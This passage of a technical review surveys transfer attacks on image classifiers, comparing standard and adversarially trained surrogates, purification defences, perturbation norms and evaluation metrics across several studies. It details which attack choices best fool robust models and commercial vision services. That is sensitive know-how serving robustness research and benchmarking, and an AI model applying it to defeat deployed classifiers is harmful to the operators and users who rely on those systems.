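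Success on the standard model is also a poor guide to which attack will do best on the robust one. TI is the weakest attack in the table on the standard ResNet-50 at both budgets, but at 16/255 it has the highest success rate on the robust model among the attacks that send no queries. In the wider set of robust models that Djilani and colleagues tested, TI at 16/255 beats the nine other single-surrogate attacks on eight of nine targets. TI smooths the gradient with a 15×15 filter, and robust models may be more sensitive to smooth patterns than to fine noise, but RobustBlack doesn't test this.

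Some results in RobustBlack are inconsistent. Admix's success rate on the standard ResNet-50 is 77.90% in one table and 99.95% in another, and LGV's rate on the robust ResNet-50 appears as both 1.33% and 2.92%. The drop in success from standard to robust models is far larger than these discrepancies, but the ranking of the attacks on the robust model at 4/255 isn't reliable. The introduction's most striking example, LGV's fall from 87.39% to 2.17%, also compares two architectures, a standard ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-18.

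### Nine robust targets

Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2020, so Djilani and colleagues repeated the test on nine models from RobustBench (their abstract counts eight). Three are ResNets with plain adversarial training. Four are large ConvNeXt and Swin models whose training added heavy data augmentation, extra pretraining and weight averaging. One is a small vision transformer with convolutional layers at the input. The last, MixedNuts, combines the outputs of a robust model and a standard one to recover accuracy on unaltered images.

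AutoAttack, which has full access to each target, gives a reference point for the transfer rates.

| Robust target | AutoAttack (white-box) | MI | TI | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| ViT-S with convolutional input | 34.8% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
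| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| MixedNuts (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | 25.5% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeds on 26% of images using the model's weights, an attacker with 1,000 score queries succeeds on about 9%, and an attacker with only a standard surrogate succeeds on about 1%. Perturbations that fool Swin-L therefore exist for at least a quarter of the images, but transfer attacks from a standard surrogate rarely find them.

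Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness against AutoAttack is a useful guide to robustness against black-box attacks. The success rates of both AutoAttack and the transfer attacks fall from ResNet-18 to the large ConvNeXt and Swin models. Among the four strongest single models, though, making the model larger lowers AutoAttack's success rate by one or two points and has no consistent effect on the transfer attacks.

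MixedNuts is the clear exception, with the lowest AutoAttack rate of the nine and the highest MI and BASES rates. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to its standard component, which resembles the attackers' standard surrogates. Their explanation fits the results for robust surrogates below, where MixedNuts does better than Swin-L against MI.

### Larger budgets, more iterations and more queries

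The robust ResNet-50 still resists MI better than the standard model at 16/255, the budget that designers of transfer attacks usually allow. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increases MI's success from 1.5% to 10.5% on the robust model and from 57.8% to 88.8% on the standard one, so the gap grows from 56 points to 78. On Swin-L at 16/255, MI reaches 3.4%, TI 6.8% and LGV 4.8%. TREMBA gains the most from the larger budget, reaching 32.7% on the robust ResNet-50 and 16.4% on Swin-L.

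Running the attacks for more iterations changes their success rates little. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of steps at 16/255 and then raised it to five times the original, MI's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose from 10.5% to 11.6% and then 12.7%. On Swin-L, some attacks did slightly worse with more steps. Admix fell from 5.1% to 4.4% and VNI from 5.3% to 4.9%, probably because the extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate.

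Doubling the queries at 16/255 raised the success rate of BASES on the robust ResNet-50 from 13.8% to only 14.1%, but it raised that of TREMBA from 32.7% to 37.8%. On Swin-L, TREMBA went from 16.4% to 20.5%, an increase of about a quarter. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of more queries negligible, which is true of BASES but not of TREMBA. At the standard budget of 4/255, both attacks remained weak on the robust ResNet-50 even with four times the computation, with BASES reaching 2.6% and TREMBA 5.2%.

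### Robust surrogates

All these attacks used standard surrogates, but developers of robust models often publish the weights, so an attacker can build adversarial images on a robust model instead. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing a standard WideResNet-101-2 with a robust one. For the two ensemble attacks, they replaced the standard ensembles with this robust model and a robust Swin-B. The budget stayed at 4/255.

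| Attack | Standard ResNet-50, standard surrogate | Standard ResNet-50, robust surrogate | Robust Swin-L, standard surrogate | Robust Swin-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 51.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| TI | 41.5% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.4% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 67.5% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

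The robust surrogate lowered the average success of 11 attacks on the standard target by about 35 points. On four robust targets, it raised success by about 6.5 points on average. GHOST's success on Swin-L rose fifteenfold, and MI reached about a third of AutoAttack's white-box rate. An attacker therefore does best with a surrogate whose robustness matches the target's. Djilani and colleagues call this match robustness alignment.

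They looked for the cause in the models' gradients. For 1,000 images, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image on each surrogate and each target, then measured the cosine similarity between the two. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the models had very different architectures and sizes. When the gradients are similar, a perturbation that follows the surrogate's gradient is more likely to raise the target's loss as well.

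The LGV results support this explanation because LGV's extra training removes the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues collected ten LGV versions of the robust WideResNet-101-2, and AutoAttack fooled all of them on every image. Ten GHOST versions of the same network kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. Although LGV starts from a robust model, it therefore attacks with models that behave like standard ones. As a result, it still fools the standard target on 81.3% of images but Swin-L on only 1.6%.

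BASES has the highest rate in the Swin-L column, 12.6%, but its new ensemble differs from the old one in more than robustness. It includes a Swin-B from the same developers as the target, with the same design and training recipe, and this resemblance probably accounts for part of BASES's lead. On the robust ResNet-18, which has no similarly close match in the ensemble, BASES reached 12.0%, slightly less than MI's 12.4%.

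### A game between attacker and defender

A transfer attacker usually has to guess whether the target is robust. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) modelled this guess as a game and asked how much a defender loses by announcing that a model has a defence.

One study covered nine attacks and 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models on CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended models on ImageNet. The budgets were those of RobustBench, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended surrogates were the models with the worst, median and best white-box robustness.

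The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI on ImageNet with the median defended surrogate, the average error rates were as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose at the same time, neither has a single best choice. The attacker wants to match the defender, and the defender wants to avoid a match. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, both choose at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker picks the undefended surrogate with a probability $p$ that makes the defender indifferent between the two columns:

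$$58.16\,p + 34.84\,(1-p) = 30.01\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.053$. By the same reasoning, the defender uses an undefended target 21.5% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%. If the defender must announce its choice first, its best option is a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%, 0.34 points higher than before. Announcing first raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points.

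Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The loss of security they measure is small, and in this example it depends on accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Attacks from the defended surrogate add 10.6 points of error on undefended targets and 8.1 on defended ones, so the defence still reduces the damage. Deploying an undefended model some of the time helps only because undefended models have about four points less error before the attack.

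Their data matter more for benchmarks than for disclosure policy. They compared a game in which the attacker can choose any attack and either kind of surrogate with one in which the surrogate must be undefended. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from undefended surrogates was OPS, which raised the error of defended targets from 12.28% to 16.89%. With a defended surrogate, VNI raised it to 29.47%. They estimate that evaluations with undefended surrogates understate the threat by the difference, which is 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points on ImageNet. The best attack with a free choice of surrogate adds 3.73 times as much error as the best attack from an undefended surrogate on CIFAR-10, and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet.

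These figures compare the strongest attack under each condition, so they apply to an attacker who knows which attack and surrogate work best. Averaged over all nine attacks, switching to the median defended surrogate added 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet. These averages are lower partly because they include weak methods such as BIA and SSAH, which did worse on defended ImageNet targets when they used the median defended surrogate.

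The ImageNet results agree well with RobustBlack. VNI added 1.7 points of error to defended targets with undefended surrogates and 8.1 points with the median defended surrogate. In RobustBlack, VNI changed 0.7% to 2.5% of the four robust targets' answers with a standard surrogate and 7.6% to 12.3% with a robust one. Both groups also found that defended surrogates work badly against undefended targets. In the larger study, the median defended surrogate caused 25 points less error on undefended ImageNet models than the undefended surrogates. LGV was again the exception. Fenaux and colleagues suspected that its extra training undoes the defence, and Djilani and colleagues measured this effect.

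The surrogate's degree of robustness seems to matter much less than whether it has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used each to attack all the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's white-box robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

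### When robust surrogates also beat standard targets

*Defense That Attacks* makes the stronger claim that adversarially trained models are better surrogates in general. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa used eight small surrogates to attack 16 large targets, and half the models in each group were adversarially trained. They generated the images with MIG, a momentum attack that uses integrated gradients (gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the input) instead of the plain gradient. The budget was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 images.

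| Surrogates | Accuracy left on adversarially trained targets | Accuracy left on standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks crafted on adversarially trained surrogates removed about 80% of the robust targets' original accuracy, compared with about 25% for attacks crafted on standard surrogates. RobustBlack and the game study also found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against robust targets. The results against standard targets, in the second column, don't match those studies, because adversarially trained surrogates did better there too, by six points.

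The budget is a likely reason for the difference. RobustBlack and the game study used 4/255 on ImageNet, a quarter of the 16/255 in *Defense That Attacks*. Zhao and colleagues also used 16/255, and their results are consistent with this explanation. They compared PGD on a standard ResNet-50 with RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate. RFA was slightly worse on DenseNet-121 (77.7% against 79.6%) and VGG-19 (68.7% against 72.7%), but much better on Inception v3 (81.1% against 43.6%) and ViT (73.3% against 21.2%). Robust models tend to rely on larger, object-level features, and an attacker may need a larger budget to change those features enough to fool a standard network.

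The similarity between surrogate and target matters too. In *Defense That Attacks*, standard surrogates were still better within an architecture family. Attacks from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. Across families, the adversarially trained surrogate was better, reducing a standard ViT-B to 34.6% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the standard one. The only standard target in RobustBlack's comparison is a ResNet-50, and its close relation to the WideResNet surrogate favours the standard surrogate. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the game study found the same disadvantage for robust surrogates at 4/255 across 68 undefended models.

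The models in *Defense That Attacks* are also only lightly defended. Their training budget was 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test. Under a direct 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, none of the 36 adversarially trained models in the full collection kept more than about 19% accuracy, while RobustBench's Swin-L keeps 59.6% under the stronger AutoAttack. The 13.2% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well modern robust models would withstand one another's adversarial examples at 4/255. A direct test would compare both kinds of surrogate on the same pairs of models at several budgets.

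Awad and colleagues use maps of the pixels that most influence each model to explain the shared weakness. For an ostrich image, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responds to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responds to feather texture and background. If robust models all rely on the same parts of an object, a perturbation that disrupts those parts should transfer between them. A few example images are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the gradient similarities in RobustBlack support the same idea.

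### Defences that hold in white-box tests and fail under transfer

White-box robustness predicted transfer fairly well for adversarially trained models, but it is a much worse predictor for purification, which cleans the image before it is classified. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 transfer attacks and a PGD baseline against 11 defences at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their success rates include ordinary errors, so the table starts with each defence's error rate on unaltered images.

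| Attack | Adversarial training | NRP | DiffPure | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| PGD | 22.1% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 48.7% |
| PI (momentum with look-ahead) | 22.8% | 93.3% | 20.4% | 73.1% |
| CDA (generator) | 26.0% | 3.9% | 62.0% | 98.1% |
| RFA (robust surrogate) | 62.0% | 21.0% | 69.4% | 62.7% |

DiffPure adds random noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its developers reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. But DiffPure lets through most of the adversarial images from CDA, a generator attack, and from RFA. NRP, a purification network, shows nearly the opposite pattern, stopping almost all the CDA images but failing against PGD and PI.

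Zhao and colleagues explain this by the kind of perturbation each defence learned to remove. NRP was trained on smooth perturbations that resemble parts of objects, which generator attacks also produce. DiffPure learned to remove fine random noise, so it handles the grainy patterns from PGD better than large, smooth ones. If an evaluation had used only one family of attacks, the choice of family would have determined which of the two defences ranked higher.

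Adversarial training withstands every attack in the comparison except RFA. The adversarially trained target has the same error rate under PGD as on unaltered images, and CDA raises it by only about four points. RFA succeeds because its surrogate is robust too, which agrees with RobustBlack. RFA also trains that surrogate with a perturbation budget twice the target's.

PubDef's developers trained it on adversarial images from 24 public models specifically to resist transfer attacks, but it still fails on nearly every CDA image. Zhao and colleagues point out that its original evaluation used a budget of 4/255. The failure therefore shows that PubDef's protection doesn't extend to 16/255, but it doesn't contradict the original figures.

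The same caution applies to DiffPure. A white-box attacker can submit a transferred image, so at equal budgets the strongest white-box attack succeeds at least as often as any transfer attack. If a transfer attack beats a reported white-box result at the same budget, the white-box attack was too weak. This can happen with purifiers because they are random and it is hard to compute gradients through them. Zhao and colleagues say that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, but a test at 16/255 can't show this for defences whose claims apply to smaller budgets.

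*Shared Vulnerabilities* provides the missing evidence at 4/255. Wang and colleagues built adversarial images on one diffusion purifier, DDIM, and averaged the loss over several random runs so that the perturbation didn't depend on one draw of noise. The images had an average success rate of 80.4% against eight other purifiers, including DiffPure, simple filters and JPEG compression. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, so the attacker knew that part of the target. Success would probably be lower if the classifier were unknown. A shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, though, since images built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers.

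*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had already reported tests of nine defences on two datasets, with attackers who adapt to the defence but don't have its weights. On each dataset, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25% over having no defence.

Some developers switch at random between several defences so that the attacker can't know which one will process an image. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that such mixtures could help, especially if attacks don't transfer well between the defences. Wang and colleagues argue that switching fails when the defences share weaknesses, as the purifiers in their test did. A developer can check for shared weaknesses before deployment by building adversarial images on each defence and measuring how often they fool the others.

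## Norms and perturbation budgets

Some findings about robust models, including whether they make better surrogates against standard targets, seem to depend on the perturbation budget. Budgets are also measured in different norms. To compare an attack tested under L∞ with one tested under L2, a reader needs to know how large the perturbations are in a common unit, and whether the attacks are equally difficult when the perturbations are the same size.

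### Converting between budgets

For ImageNet, RobustBench fixes the L∞ budget at 4/255, and researchers who test its models usually use the same budget so that they can compare their results with the leaderboard. For TA-Bench, Li and colleagues chose 8/255 under L∞ and 5 under L2 to keep the perturbations almost imperceptible. The 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses 16/255, as do most papers that introduce transfer attacks, which makes its results easier to compare with theirs. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* describes tests at 0.1, or 25.5/255. The researchers chose 0.1 after trying several values, reasoning that an attacker wants the largest perturbation that people won't notice. They admit that some mild noise was visible at that size and call the experiment a stress test.

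An L∞ budget also limits the L2 length of a perturbation δ. If an image has $N$ values and none of them changes by more than ε, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon\sqrt{N}$$

A perturbation with an L∞ budget of ε has an L2 norm of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of values in the image. It reaches this limit when every value changes by exactly ε. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388. Dividing an L2 budget by 388 gives the change per value when an attacker uses the full budget and changes every value equally.

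| Budget on a 224×224 colour image | Greatest L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L2 3 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
| L2 5 | 5.0 | 3.3/255 |
| L∞ 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| L∞ 8/255 | 12.2 | 8/255 |
| L∞ 16/255 | 24.3 | 16/255 |
| L∞ 0.1 | 38.8 | 25.5/255 |

TA-Bench's L2 budget of 5 therefore allows only 41% of the L2 length that its L∞ budget does, although Li and colleagues describe both as almost imperceptible. The conversion between the norms also depends on image size, so an L2 budget is incomplete without one. At 299×299, the usual input size of Inception v3, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of 16.2, and an L2 budget of 5, spread evenly, comes to 2.5/255 per value.

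Budgets of equal length can differ in difficulty, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change. With an L2 budget of 5, the attacker could switch 25 colour values from 0 to 1, about eight pixels' worth, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. No L∞ budget in the table permits that. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using strong white-box attacks on ten ImageNet models, all adversarially trained under L∞. Two of the models were almost level at L∞ 4/255, classifying 45.3% and 46.1% of images correctly. At L2 3, where the longest perturbation allowed is at most half as long, the first model's accuracy fell to 4.8% and the second's to 25.6%.

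A transfer attacker may gain less from this freedom, because finding the few values that matter most to a particular model takes that model's gradients, and the surrogate's gradients only roughly approximate them. Even so, the example shows that the tests in the table can't be treated as equally hard.

### Different lengths inside the same ball

Two attacks with the same L∞ budget can produce perturbations of very different L2 length. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, which gives the greatest possible length, except where a value is too close to black or white to move that far. I-FGSM reaches this length only if each value's gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

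A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose I-FGSM takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, and the sign at each step is an independent draw with average $m$. With $m = 1$ the sign never changes, and with $m = 0$ it is a coin toss. The root-mean-square change per value is then

$$\alpha\sqrt{T + T(T-1)m^2}$$

With ten steps and a budget of 16/255, this gives an L2 length of 24.3 for $m = 1$, 13.9 for $m = 0.5$ and 7.7 for $m = 0$. Real gradients are not independent draws, but the length clearly still grows with $m$. Momentum smooths out changes of sign, so MI-FGSM should usually produce longer perturbations than I-FGSM, and some of its better transfer may come from the extra length.

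The perturbation's L2 length also depends on the step size. TA-Bench takes 100 steps of 1/255 inside a ball of 8/255. With that schedule, even random signs would spread the values almost evenly across the allowed range, giving an L2 length of about 7.5. This is 61% of the maximum of 12.2, compared with 32% for the ten-step version. The usual ten-step schedule therefore puts an attack with an erratic gradient at a disadvantage in two ways, because its perturbation points in a less consistent direction and is also shorter.

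Some attacks minimise the size of the perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and the older BL-BFGS attack look for a small L2 change that fools the surrogate, but they can still change a few values a lot. A perturbation that changes only 1% of the values, each by 16/255, has the same L∞ norm as an FGSM perturbation at that budget, but an L2 length of 2.4 instead of 24.3. Even when two perturbations have equal length, one may be much easier for people to see.

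### Which norm goes with transfer

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tests this directly on object recognition. The researchers sent images built with nine attacks to four commercial services and compared error rates with the size of the perturbations. The correlation with error rate was above 0.8 for the L2 norm and at most 0.41 for the L∞ norm.

Even that weaker correlation came mostly from L2, because the two norms rise and fall together to some extent. Let $X_2$, $X_\infty$ and $Y$ be the L2 norm, the L∞ norm and the error rate, each divided by its standard deviation. The correlation between the two norms was 0.51, so the part of $X_\infty$ that L2 can't predict is $r = X_\infty - 0.51\,X_2$, and

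$$\text{Cov}(r, Y) = \text{Corr}(X_\infty, Y) - 0.51 \cdot \text{Corr}(X_2, Y)$$

If L2 has a correlation of 0.8 with the error rate, the second term is about 0.41, which already accounts for the highest L∞ correlation reported. With the exact values for each service, the remainder was slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.07. After accounting for L2 length, the L∞ norm had almost no remaining correlation with success.

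The L∞ budget can still matter. The researchers gave every budget-limited attack the same ε of 0.1, and the iterative ones all reached it, so the L∞ norm barely varied among them and couldn't explain much of the difference in transfer. When Djilani and colleagues raised the budget itself, success rates rose sharply on standard models. The correlation shows only that, among attacks with the same L∞ budget, those with larger L2 norms tended to transfer better. The single-step attacks had some of the largest L2 norms and the size-minimising attacks some of the smallest, and these two groups would probably differ in transfer for other reasons too.

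In a second experiment, which goes beyond correlation, the researchers changed every value in each image at random by +0.1 or −0.1, trying up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These perturbations use no gradients and have the largest L2 norm the L∞ budget allows. The table compares them with the average over all attacks on ResNet surrogates, which the researchers estimated in a separate regression.

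| Service | Error rate with random ±0.1 patterns | Average error rate over all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu Cloud | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Aliyun | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| AWS Rekognition | 16.5% | 7.1% |

The comparison favours the random patterns because the average includes attacks such as CW that are designed to keep perturbations small. But a method that ignores gradients should not beat an average of nine gradient-based attacks by this much if the transfer came mainly from shared adversarial directions. Perturbation length doesn't fully explain the gap either, since FGSM perturbations are just as long and FGSM's estimated error rate on Google's service is only about 30% in the regression. Testing random patterns without first checking them on the surrogate would separate the surrogate's contribution from the services' general sensitivity to noise at 25.5/255.

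Two attacks with the same ε can produce perturbations of different L2 lengths. A new attack with a more consistent gradient may succeed more often because it uses more of the ball. The rules allow this, but the paper may then attribute the gain to a better direction when it came from length. Reporting the average L2 length beside each success rate would let readers tell these apart, and it takes almost no extra computation.

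### Measuring distortion instead of success

Maho removes perturbation length from the comparison. The argument starts with an attacker who builds adversarial images on a robust surrogate and uses them on a weaker model. An attack that seeks the smallest successful perturbation will need a large one to fool the robust surrogate, and a perturbation of that size will fool almost any weaker model. The high success rate is therefore little evidence that the surrogate was a good choice.

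Maho measures the size of a perturbation by its distortion,

$$\text{dist}(x', x) = \frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with colour values on the scale from 0 to 255. This is the root-mean-square change per value. It doesn't depend on image size, and it corresponds to the last column of the conversion table, so an L2 budget of 5 is a distortion of 3.3.

The transfer attack supplies only a direction. After building an adversarial image on the surrogate, Maho keeps the direction $u$ of its perturbation, scales it to a distortion of 1, and asks how far along it the image must move before the target makes a mistake:

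$$d = \min\{\delta : f_t(x + \delta u) \neq y\}$$

Repeating this for every image gives a list of minimal distortions. The attack's success rate at distortion $D$ is the share of images whose minimal distortion is below $D$. Maho calls the curve of success rate against $D$ the operating characteristic.

It can be compared with two reference curves. The first uses the smallest distortion found for each image by any of four white-box attacks, which have full access to the target. The second uses the best result from three query-based attacks, which see only the target's top label and get 2,000 queries each. For one target, CoaT-Lite Small, the white-box attacks fooled the model on half of the images at a distortion of 0.19, and the query-based attacks did so at 9.7. A perturbation inside an L∞ ball of 8/255 can't have a distortion above 8, so the query-based attacks needed a larger distortion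 on the median image than TA-Bench's L∞ budget allows.

The score locates the transfer attack between the two references. Maho defines it through the areas between the curves. For a finite set of images, this works out to a comparison of average distortions:

$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{\text{white-box}}}$$

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs no more distortion than the white-box attacks, and 0 means it does no better than the query-based ones. Scores can be negative, with no lower limit.

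Here is an invented example with four images and two transfer attacks.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box reference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Black-box reference | 4 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Transfer attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0.51 |
| Transfer attack B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 15 | −0.51 |

Attack A scores (10 − 5) / (10 − 0.2), or 0.51. Attack B needs half as much distortion as A on each of the first three images, but it does so badly on the fourth that its score is negative. An attacker limited to a distortion of 4 would still prefer B, which succeeds on three of the four images, while A succeeds on two. The score reflects the whole range of distortions, and a single very hard image can dominate it.

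Distortions this extreme do occur. Against ConViT-Base, a vision transformer, an image of a computer mouse needed a distortion of 5.6 with the best source model, 35.9 with a randomly chosen one and 87.8 with the worst. For an image of a tram against DPN-92, a convolutional network, the corresponding distortions were 6.9, 33.3 and 128.7. The largest of these destroy the picture, so no attacker would use them, but the score still gives the difference between 88 and 129 as much weight as the difference between 1 and 42.

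### The 48-model results

Maho ran three transfer attacks, DI, TAIG and DWP, with 48 ImageNet models as both sources and targets, on 100 images that all 48 classify correctly. TAIG combines augmentation with integrated gradients, and DWP prunes the surrogate's weights to create several variants of it. Most of the analysis excludes sources that share the target's architecture, leaving about 45 sources per target.

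| Choice of source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random source | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Best source, known in advance | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Three random sources | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Best three sources, known in advance | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With a random source, all three attacks did worse on average than the query-based reference. When the attacker had to use one source for every image, even the best source scored below 0.5, which is closer to the query-based reference than to the white-box one. Choosing the best source for each image raised the score to about 0.5, because the source with the best overall record was the best one for only about 60% of images.

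The method also separates direction from length, which a success rate at a fixed ε can't do. When Maho took directions from attacks that don't aim for transfer and chose the best sources, I-FGSM and PGD scored 0.29 and DeepFool 0.03, compared with 0.52 for DI. DI's advantage at equal budgets therefore doesn't come only from longer perturbations. Its lead comes from the harder images, though. On images that need only a small distortion, DeepFool and BP, another white-box attack, beat DI. Two papers could therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders, even if both measured them honestly, because one used a very small L2 budget and the other a large one.

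An attacker doesn't know the best source in advance, so Maho also tested ways to guess it. One method builds an image on each available model and measures how little distortion it needs to fool the attacker's other models. This raised DI's score from −0.16 to 0.38 without querying the target. Weighting the result by an estimate of how similar each source is to the target, which takes 200 queries with ordinary images, raised the score to 0.40. Most of the gain needed no queries, so a low score for a random source describes an attacker who skips this simple check.

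Several features of Maho's study limit what the scores mean. The 100 images have to suit all 48 models, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with low accuracy, so they are probably easier to classify than typical ImageNet pictures. Every source-target pair uses the same images, so the large number of pairs does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of images. The study also assumes an oracle that reports the exact distance at which the attack fools the target, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the distance or search for it with a few queries. The transfer attacks scored poorly even though this assumption favours them.

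Other choices work against transfer attacks. The query-based reference gets up to 6,000 queries per image across its three methods, while the transfer attacker gets at most a short search along one line. A negative score means that queries help an attacker more than a randomly chosen surrogate does. That is a fair conclusion about overall threat but a harsh way to judge an attack meant for situations where queries are impossible. The L2 measure may also suit some attacks better than others, since I-FGSM, PGD and DI all take sign steps designed for an L∞ ball. An L∞ version of the score might rank the attacks differently.

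### Crossing curves

Defences have the same problem as attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues describe each model by its robustness–perturbation curve. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest perturbation that their attacks found for image $i$, the curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at a budget of ε. A leaderboard reads this curve at one point. If one model's curve starts higher and falls faster than another's, the two will cross, and the point that the leaderboard happens to use decides which model looks better.

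One example comes from CIFAR-10 under L2, where the reference budget is 0.5. At that budget, a model trained on perturbations in three norms at once classified 58.9% of images correctly, while a model trained only under L∞ classified 70.3% correctly. A 2026 leaderboard would put the L∞ model 11 points ahead, but the order reverses at larger budgets, so someone worried about larger perturbations would choose the model trained on three norms.

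To see how often rankings change with the budget, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably comes from the ends of the range, where every model is close to its unperturbed accuracy or to zero and a few images can change a rank. Many places in the middle of the range are also nearly tied. At L∞ 8/255, for example, the top two CIFAR-10 models each had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 1,000 test images. Crossings past the reference budget were rarer under L∞, where the paper reports only one pair.

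The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares models without a chosen ε. For every image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. These distances describe an imaginary best defence, and a model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that defence's curve. The area under such a curve equals the average smallest perturbation, so the DOI is the model's average distance as a share of the imaginary defence's average. In the CIFAR-10 example, the model trained in three norms has a DOI of 60.4% and its rival 59.5%, so the two are nearly tied over the whole range despite an 11-point gap at one budget.

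The DOI averages distances, so, like Maho's score, it gives weight to perturbations far larger than any a defender cares about. It is also relative to the pool of models, so adding one very strong model lowers every other model's figure. Scionis and colleagues therefore publish a fixed reference pool. They also warn that the area does not show whether a model is strong at small or large perturbations, so anyone with a particular threat in mind should look at the curve itself.

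The index still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI under L∞ came 16th of 20 under L2, and a model trained under L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, came third under L2 and 16th under L∞. These results all come from white-box attacks, so they show the distances at which adversarial examples exist, and a transfer attacker will usually need larger perturbations. But transfer evaluations that report one budget have the same limitation, and a target's rank by transfer success could shift in the same way.

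### A smaller budget for untargeted attacks

*Shared Vulnerabilities* (Wang et al., July 2026) argues that the usual test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, overstates transfer because a perturbation that large can damage the image's content, and many models will then fail even if they share no weakness. It recommends an untargeted attack at 4/255 as the main test, since damage is less likely at that size, and a targeted attack at 16/255 as a second test, since general damage is unlikely to push an image into one chosen class. Wang et al. also tried targeted attacks at 4/255 but rejected them as a main test because almost nothing transfers.

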